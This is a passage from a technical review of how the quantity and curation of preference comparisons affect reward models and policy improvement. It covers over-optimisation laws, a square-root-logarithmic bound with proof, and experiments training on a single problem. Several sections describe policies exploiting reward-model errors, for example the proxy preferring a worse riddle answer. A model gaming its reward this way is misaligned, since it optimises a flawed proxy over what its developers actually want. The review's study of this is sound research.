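A reward model trained on the forum pairs and 7,000 labelled pairs did better on both tests than one trained on 100,000 labelled pairs without the forum pairs. The three datasets differ in more than size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. But the results suggest that the number of new comparisons a developer needs depends heavily on what the reward model has already learned.

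### What curation changes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million preference pairs from public sources, with their original labels, to a small, carefully checked dataset did not improve the reward model. Checking the added pairs and removing or correcting the bad ones raised performance throughout, and the gain was greatest when the largest batch was added. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, or 1.8 per cent of a 16-million-pair mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

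To curate the data, annotators verified a small set of pairs, and language models then labelled many more, using similar human-verified pairs as examples in the prompt. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-verified examples recovered 0.9 points.

How the annotators worked also mattered. Starting from a score of 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. That gain may be chance, since batches of data in this experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. Annotators who also had notes on what a good answer needed raised the score to 72.1, and those who could also use search engines and run code raised it to 74.2. At one point per doubling, a gain of 3.2 points would take eight or nine times as many comparisons.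 The one-point rate comes from a different test, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that checking labels can be a better use of effort than collecting more of them.

The team also reused pairs it had discarded for having the wrong label. It swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and added them to the 26 million curated pairs, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

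These results also complicate the finding that more data does not improve accuracy on subjective preferences. On a test of human preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 77.3 per cent, while the best score in the table above is 68.9. The scoring methods differ slightly, and Skywork drew on more than forty public datasets, some of which may resemble the test. Still, the plateau that Wang and colleagues found is probably due more to forum votes than to subjective preferences in general.

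### When higher accuracy does not mean a better policy

Rising accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee that more comparisons will produce a better model, partly because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin saw accuracy rise on such pairs while the RewardBench score stayed flat or fell. Scores on outside benchmarks also become less reliable once developers start to aim for them. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, when open reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently rise.

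In reinforcement learning, the pairs that matter are the ones the policy generates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared these with other pairs in a simulation. They used an existing reward model as the gold reward and trained five new ones on its labels. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and how many came from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows three of these and a sixth, built by keeping the gold reward's ranking but moving its scores closer together.

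| Source of the reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Gold ranking, scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Of the three trained reward models, the first is the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's responses, so a developer who tested on UltraFeedback would choose it over the other two. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

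Even a reward model that ranks the right pairs accurately can train a policy slowly if its scores vary little across the responses that the policy is likely to write. The last column shows this variation. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the responses the same way, so they have the same accuracy. But reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each response according to how far its score is from the average. That distance is 0.5 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, so the second barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. In their experiment, the perfectly accurate model whose scores were close together improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

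After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed reward model, which no one would deliberately train, and the comparison includes only a few reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues and over-optimisation sets in. Picking the best of several responses uses only their ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task.

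Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a broader test, training four language models with each of 13 existing reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason they give is that an error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. Another is that scoring a mediocre response too low can help, because a policy that is well rewarded for mediocre responses may settle on them and take a long time to find better ones. When they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are probably harmless, it usually predicted the gains better, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

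Both studies used policies of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a reward model in place of human judges, so the exact correlations may not carry over to larger systems. Better reward models can produce better policies. When Wang and colleagues added their forum-trained model to the Qwen team's training process, scores on internal evaluations rose by 4 to 8 per cent. But a one-point gain in accuracy doesn't always improve the policy by the same amount, so a curve of accuracy against comparisons can't show how many comparisons are worth buying. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It measures how much the gold reward improves as the number of comparisons increases from 600 to 300,000, and describes the improvement with a square-root-logarithmic law that the next section explains.

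## How much a model can improve from a fixed number of comparisons

A fixed number of comparisons limits how much preference training can improve a policy. The reward model trained on them is imperfect, so training the policy too much against it leads to over-optimisation. The improvement therefore depends on the number of comparisons and how far training moves the policy from its starting point.

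### How gold reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured in simulation how much a model can improve from a fixed number of comparisons. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project scored the responses instead. In each of 100,000 pairs, the response with the higher score, called the gold reward, was labelled as better. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 others.

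They optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the policy's weights, but the selected responses have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, so it has a KL divergence too. The usual formula for this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the true divergence can be much smaller. For a policy with only two equally likely responses, it can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula gives 1.4 at $n = 10$ and keeps growing with $n$.

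As the divergence grows, the gold reward averaged over many prompts rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses and an answer about tornadoes from a hundred. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however. From 30,000 responses to the same riddle, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that had a gold reward of 0.55.

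With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both values depend on the method. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 ($d = 2.5$) and returns to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving $b$ would double the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate for $n$ up to 60,000.

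The errors do more damage as the policy moves further from the reference model because their effect is exponential. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the proxy overrates a response by 1, the policy overweights it by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to a correctly scored response. The factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact expression for the loss in gold reward, and this exponential factor drives the loss. More comparisons should help by reducing the errors.

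*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### How the curve changes with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons while holding the proxy at 12 million parameters. For best-of-$n$, they also tried every combination of proxy size and number of comparisons. More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation.

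Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and the gold reward hardly improved after optimisation. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup. The threshold was also measured on GPT-3-era models, so 2,000 is probably not a minimum for current reward models, which start out with far more relevant knowledge.

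The paper also tested whether the small datasets failed only because the proxy got too few training steps. The table gives the held-out loss, averaged over proxy sizes. Guessing gives 0.693.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Repeating old comparisons was less effective than collecting new ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass through 8,000, but they lowered the loss by only 0.009 from the level of random guessing, compared with 0.038 for the larger dataset. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward after optimisation.

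What Gao and colleagues did not find was a law for dataset size. For the size of the proxy, $a$ and $b$ followed roughly logarithmic trends, so they could predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. They described the trends with dataset size as less clean. Their results therefore can't tell a developer how much higher the peak would be with twice as many comparisons. (Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes may also raise the curve, which a later section discusses.)

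### The square-root-logarithmic law

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a law for dataset size, derived from a simplified model of preference training.

The model starts with a large pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the logistic function here). Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, so if $p = 0.01$, about one response in a hundred suits it. A judge compares $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt to come.

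The starting policy picks among the suitable responses without regard to their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The improved policy can use the judge's labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed a budget $K$. Its average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more comparisons can't raise it when $K$ is smaller, and moving the policy further can't raise it when the data term is smaller.

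The proof derives one limit from the divergence alone and another from the data alone. Since both must hold, the lower one applies.

**The limit from the divergence.**

1. For any quantity $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. This is a standard inequality.
2. Let $P$ describe the improved policy and $Q$ the starting policy, and let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number.
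3. The starting policy ignores rewards, so $R$ is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. For such a draw, $\log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f] = t^2\sigma^2/2$.
4. The inequality becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, so $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the divergence, because responses far above the average are rare under the starting policy.

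**The limit from the data.**

1. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so the others are worth $\mu$ on average.
2. The labels can't do better than reveal the exact reward of every compared response. With that knowledge, the policy would pick the best one that suits the prompt, or an average response if none of them beats $\mu$. Let $Z$ be its gain in that case, so that $\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z]$.
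3. $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the compared responses that suit the prompt. On average there are at most $2pM$ of them, and each adds $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. So $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
4. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This has the same form as the last step of the divergence proof, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so its smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

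Aouad and colleagues describe a way to get close to the limit even though a real comparison shows only which response is better. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which ranks them all, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked suitable one. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rank 774 responses. Because $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$, the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$ when $K$ and $M$ are large. If the judge makes random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same law holds, but getting as close to the limit may take more comparisons.

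Real rewards are not exactly normal. In the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side. This matters little for the divergence limit, because *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a square-root limit for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution.

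### What the limit implies

The table gives the limit from the data for two values of $p$.

| Share of responses that suit a prompt | 600 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 3.8σ | 5.2σ |
| $p = 0.01$ | 2.3σ | 4.2σ |

For 600 comparisons and $p = 1$, $\log(1 + 1{,}200)$ is 7.1, and the limit is the square root of twice that, or 3.8σ. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons (300,000) raises the limit by only 37 per cent, to 5.2σ. Raising it by another $\sigma$, to 6.2σ, would take about 86 million comparisons.

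When $p$ is 0.01, only about 12 of the 1,200 responses in the smaller dataset suit any given prompt. The limit starts lower but rises by 84 per cent with the larger dataset, so extra comparisons raise the limit more when each one is relevant to few prompts.

The law also suggests how far to move the policy. With $p = 1$, a divergence above 7.1 can't raise the limit for 600 comparisons, and one above 13.3 can't raise it for 300,000. With $p = 0.01$, these thresholds fall to 2.6 and 8.7. Moving the policy further only gives it more opportunity to exploit errors. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer can't calculate the right divergence from the formula and has to use held-out data to decide when to stop.

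### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then measured the gold reward of best-of-$N$ on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the peak for each proxy.

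They also tried exponential tilting, which weights the 8,192 responses to each prompt according to their proxy reward. This imitates the optimal policy for a given KL penalty without training one. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each curve accounts for, for three curves fitted to the peak gold reward under tilting. The values for best-of-$N$ were similar.

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
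|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or to $M$ (which fitted even worse). It gives much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. With noisy labels, where about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With exact labels, the difference between the two fits was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

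The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If $\log M$ is rescaled to match $\sqrt{\log M}$ at both ends of this range, the curves differ by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. They diverge more outside this range. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 58 per cent of the earlier rise under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74 per cent under $\log M$.

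A bigger limitation is that the number of comparisons and the number of prompts grew together, so the results can't separate their effects. Every prompt came with 300 pairs, and the datasets ranged from 2 prompts to 1,000. If the within-prompt correlation were 0.3, 300 pairs on one prompt would carry about as much information as 3.3 independent comparisons, and the largest dataset would carry about as much as 3,300. The experiment can't show whether ten pairs per prompt would have done as well, or how much 300,000 pairs on 300,000 different prompts would have added.

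Proxies with larger datasets also received more training. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the smallest dataset received one update and the one with the largest received 500. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over the data did not help, which suggests that the data mattered more than the number of updates, but even their smallest datasets gave the proxy more than one update.

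The law describes these results well, but the experiment doesn't confirm the model behind it. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a label gives no information about any response outside its pair. Every test response in the experiment was new, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. It makes more sense if a "response" stands for a kind of answer that many prompts share, with $p$ measuring how widely each kind applies, but $p$ would then have to be small. The largest $N$ corresponds to a divergence of about 8, so with $p = 1$ the divergence would have become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and the gain should have levelled off there. The amount of data would stay the tighter limit up to 300,000 comparisons only if $p$ were about 0.005 or less.

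Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They used best-of-$N$ and tilting, which both select from an unchanged model's responses, and trained policies may gain less from the same reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-$N$ came close to this maximum at every divergence, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. At high divergence, best-of-$N$ needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt to come close, which takes too much computation for everyday use. A law fitted to best-of-$N$ is therefore better treated as an upper limit for trained policies than as a prediction of how much they will improve.

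### Policies trained against a fixed reward model

Hou and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter policies with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts. The proxy reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on benchmarks such as MATH (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming) rose quickly at first and then improved only marginally.

The reward models did not change during this training, so the experiment shows that adding prompts without labels soon stops helping when the comparisons stay the same. It did not test the effect of adding comparisons. Each policy also moved further from its starting point as it trained on more prompts, so the levelling off could be due to the reward model's errors or to the PPO method. Hou and colleagues considered both explanations. The same reward models produced much larger gains with best-of-$N$ than with PPO, which suggests that they were not the only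 limit on improvement.

Benchmark scores also differ from gold reward. A policy may keep improving in tone or clarity while its mathematics score stays flat, or it may get worse in ways that a mathematics test can't detect.

When Shen and colleagues trained on their enlarged set of six million prompts, the overall test score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then gradually fell. Their reward model, which compared each response with a reference answer, scored the policy's response higher on about 90 per cent of the newly collected prompts. They read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference answer.

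Policy size also affects the gain. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.4 points on reasoning benchmarks for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy gained less, although its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

The gain from a fixed set of comparisons also depends on the model that learns from them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same set of about 21,800 pairs of stories, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which the judge compares new responses that the policy generates during training.

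With the same number of human or gold labels, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold Elo rating of 1,488 using a judge of its own size and 1,719 using the 14-billion-parameter judge. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 231 means the second policy would win about 79 per cent of comparisons against the first. Human readers might see a smaller difference, since the gold judge belongs to the same model family as the others.

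In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues lowered the KL penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, on a different scale from the ratings above, and the approximate divergence rose from 0.06 to 0.89. In terms of the law, the policies with the stronger penalty had moved too little to benefit fully from the comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter policy had the opposite problem when it trained with a judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. It peaked at around step 130 of 460 and then got worse.

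### DPO on growing datasets

Ordinary DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so changing their number shows the effect on the policy. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of three datasets, with three runs for each share. This produced 45 models, and they trained another 15 on a combined dataset. An AI judge compared each model's answers to the MT-Bench questions with the original model's answers. They measured improvement as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

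| Dataset | Training pairs | Best improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Questions and answers, smaller set | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Questions and answers, larger set | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

More data generally helped, but not steadily. On the combined dataset, the average improvement dropped at 60 per cent of the data and recovered with more. One of the three runs followed a different path from the other two, and Bernardelle and Demartini could not fully explain the drop.

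The experiment is too noisy to test the shape of the curve. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. If $p = 1$, going from 20 to 100 per cent of the combined dataset raises the theoretical limit by only about 8 per cent, which would turn an improvement of 15 points into one of about 16.

The combined dataset has a much larger advantage, with an average improvement of 15.4, well above the best result from any single dataset. Its shares averaged about 40,000 pairs, fewer than the full 50,880 in the larger question-and-answer set, so the number of pairs alone can't explain the gap. Greater variety is the most likely reason, although the experiment did not test other mixtures.

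In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), adding pairs by sampling more responses, without adding prompts, barely changed DPO's score on one measure of an instruction-following benchmark. The score was 80.6 with 5,000 pairs, 80.9 with 15,000 and 80.3 with 20,000.

With DPO, a larger dataset usually also means more updates, which can move the policy further from its starting point, so the best amount of data can be less than all of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented models, found that the best number of preference pairs differed from one task to another. It tested several dataset sizes along with several learning rates and chose the combination that scored best on its development evaluations.

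## Training on very few prompts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (April 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single mathematics problem and got nearly the same test scores as with 1,209 problems. They used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, not preference training, so the result may not carry over to preference learning.

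### One mathematics problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model specialised for mathematics. One of the training problems gives the wind pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce a different pressure on a larger sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled 8 responses to each copy, or 1,024 responses per training step. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO, treating the 8 responses to each copy as one group.

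| Training problems | MATH500 (500 competition problems) | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| One geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

To find these two problems, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during that run. But the ranking did not matter much. They trained separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points.

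The scores are also somewhat too high because Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six benchmarks, which contain 1,547 problems in total. They did the same for the larger training sets, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the scores. But a developer with one training problem and no test problems would not have known when to stop training.

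### Improvement after the model has solved the problem

The model's accuracy on its one training problem approached 100 per cent before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. Training on the sail problem raised the average test score by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation.

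It is surprising because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is right. Each response gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}.$$

$R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and sd is the standard deviation. If all eight rewards are 1, every numerator is 0.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model keeps making occasional mistakes. Their loss includes an entropy term, which encourages varied output and so causes some errors. If accuracy is 99.5 per cent, about 4 per cent of groups contain a wrong answer, or five of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with one wrong answer, that response has an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4, so training strongly discourages the rare mistake. Without the entropy term, test scores improved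 little after step 150. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the solved problem acts as a check on new ways of reasoning, because training discourages any that get the known answer wrong.

The model did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million responses, it began to surround its correct working with gibberish in several languages. Its responses to test problems stayed readable, and it still scored 74 per cent on MATH500.

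### Control runs

Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem with parts of the method removed or changed. The table gives the best MATH500 score from each run.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 74.8 |
| Reward-driven part of the loss only | 71.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0 |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4 |
| Stored answer replaced by 4, which the model can learn to give | 57.0 |
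| Stored answer replaced by a number the model never gives | 64.4 |

The reward clearly matters, but the model improved by 27 points without one. Much of that improvement probably came from better formatting. The grader looks for the final answer inside a particular marker, which the untrained model used in only 60 per cent of its MATH500 responses. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, the average over the six benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 29.2. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 35.0, so about two-thirds of the gain required no information about which answers were correct.

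The same was true of the larger set of 1,209 problems, where the format reward alone raised the average to 28.7, compared with 35.9 for the full reward. Training on one problem could match training on 1,209 partly because, in both cases, the model mostly learned how to present an answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried putting the sail problem and a model-generated solution into the prompt, without any training. This raised the average to 25.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 22.4 to 37.4, not far below the 40.2 the model reached after training on the problem.

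### Why one prompt is not one piece of data

In 2,000 steps, the model wrote about two million responses to its one problem and received a grade for each. The responses changed during training. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) points out that when a model improves, so does the distribution that supplies its training data. A fixed file with two million copies of one solution would contain much less information.

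The ceiling on effective sample size, $n/r$, helps explain what a model can learn from those responses. With one prompt, the ceiling is $1/r$. If the thing being learned differs between prompts, with $r = 0.3$, two million responses are equivalent to about three independent ones. A rule such as "put the final answer in the marker" is equally right for every problem, so $r$ is close to 0, and at $r = 0.001$ the ceiling is 1,000. The formula describes averages, not training, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that one prompt can teach habits that help on every problem and very little else.

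Repetition still has limits. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training constant and reduced the number of distinct mathematics problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly change test results, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Wang and colleagues repeated their problem far more often, but they reported the best checkpoint, so their result does not show any later decline. *Prompt replay* (2026) similarly reports that reusing problems the model solves about half the time speeds up early progress, but too much reuse can make progress level off sooner.

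### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason was already in the base model and that training brought it out. The argument has four steps:

1. **The model can already solve many of the test problems, but not reliably.** The usual measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts has a pass@64 of about 96 per cent. Before any training, the model gave the correct answer to the sail problem, 12.7, in 58 per cent of its responses.
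2. **Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes.** Two of the 14 problems almost never earned a reward, one because its stored answer was wrong and the other because it was too hard. They raised the MATH500 score by only 18 and 9 points, less than training with no reward at all.
3. **One problem contains almost no new knowledge.** The sail problem needs some algebra and a cube root, but training on it raised the model's score in number theory from 24 to 79 per cent.
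4. **So training must have changed something that all the problems have in common.** Candidates include presenting the answer properly, finishing the calculation and rechecking the work. One problem gives enough practice at these.

If the argument is right, few prompts should be enough where a model already has the ability and should fail where it doesn't.

A January 2026 follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues), fits the first prediction. Training a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one elementary algebra problem, which contains no biology, raised its score on biology questions from 5.1 to 51.7 per cent. Showing the model the problem as an example, without training, raised the score to 40.3. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and 5.1 per cent is probably worse than guessing, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer.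 Averaged over all subjects, the model scored 29.2 after training on this problem and 25.0 after training on a selected set of 1,389 mathematics problems. Training on the best single problem, which combined DNA, chemical bonds and the energy of light, gave 30.8.

The benefit of training on one problem varies between models, however. Wang and colleagues trained four other models on the sail problem and on larger sets. The table shows the average scores over the six benchmarks.

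| Model | Before | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general) | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | not reported | 19.8 |

Training on one problem gave 59 to 87 per cent of the gain from training on the full set. With 16 problems, the figure was at least 90 per cent in every case for which Wang and colleagues reported it, so using a handful of problems looks much safer than using one. The Llama model gained little from any amount of data.

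### Where one example fails

In *Mirage or Method?* (August 2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the second prediction. They used pass@$k$ to classify each combination of model and task as well matched or poorly matched, then trained on either one example or a full dataset. The single example was a mathematics problem for the mathematics test and a logic puzzle for the other tests. "Operations" are puzzles about newly defined arithmetic operations, and SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle.

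| Model and test | Match | Before | One example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Good | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, operations | Good | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operations | Good | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Poor | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Poor | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | Poor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

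Training on one example helped only on well-matched tasks. Training on the full dataset also worked on the poorly matched ones, so the models could learn to solve those puzzles, but not from a single example.

The SynLogic rows are weaker evidence than they look. The models failed the selected puzzle in all of their first attempts, so they initially had nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a better test with two other puzzles, which Qwen had solved in 5 and 1 of its 16 initial attempts. Both models soon learned to solve these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types.

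In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, an algebra problem helped with biology. The results probably differ because the Qwen model already knew a good deal of biology and needed only to answer properly, while each new type of puzzle required a method that the models did not have.

The results in mathematics may instead reflect memorisation. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B the first 80 per cent of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 40 per cent of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding incorrect answers raised the scores of Qwen3-8B but not those of a Llama or an OLMo model, and attributes such gains to memorised answers. Researchers still disagree about this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings on random rewards, which made reasoning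 worse in some runs.

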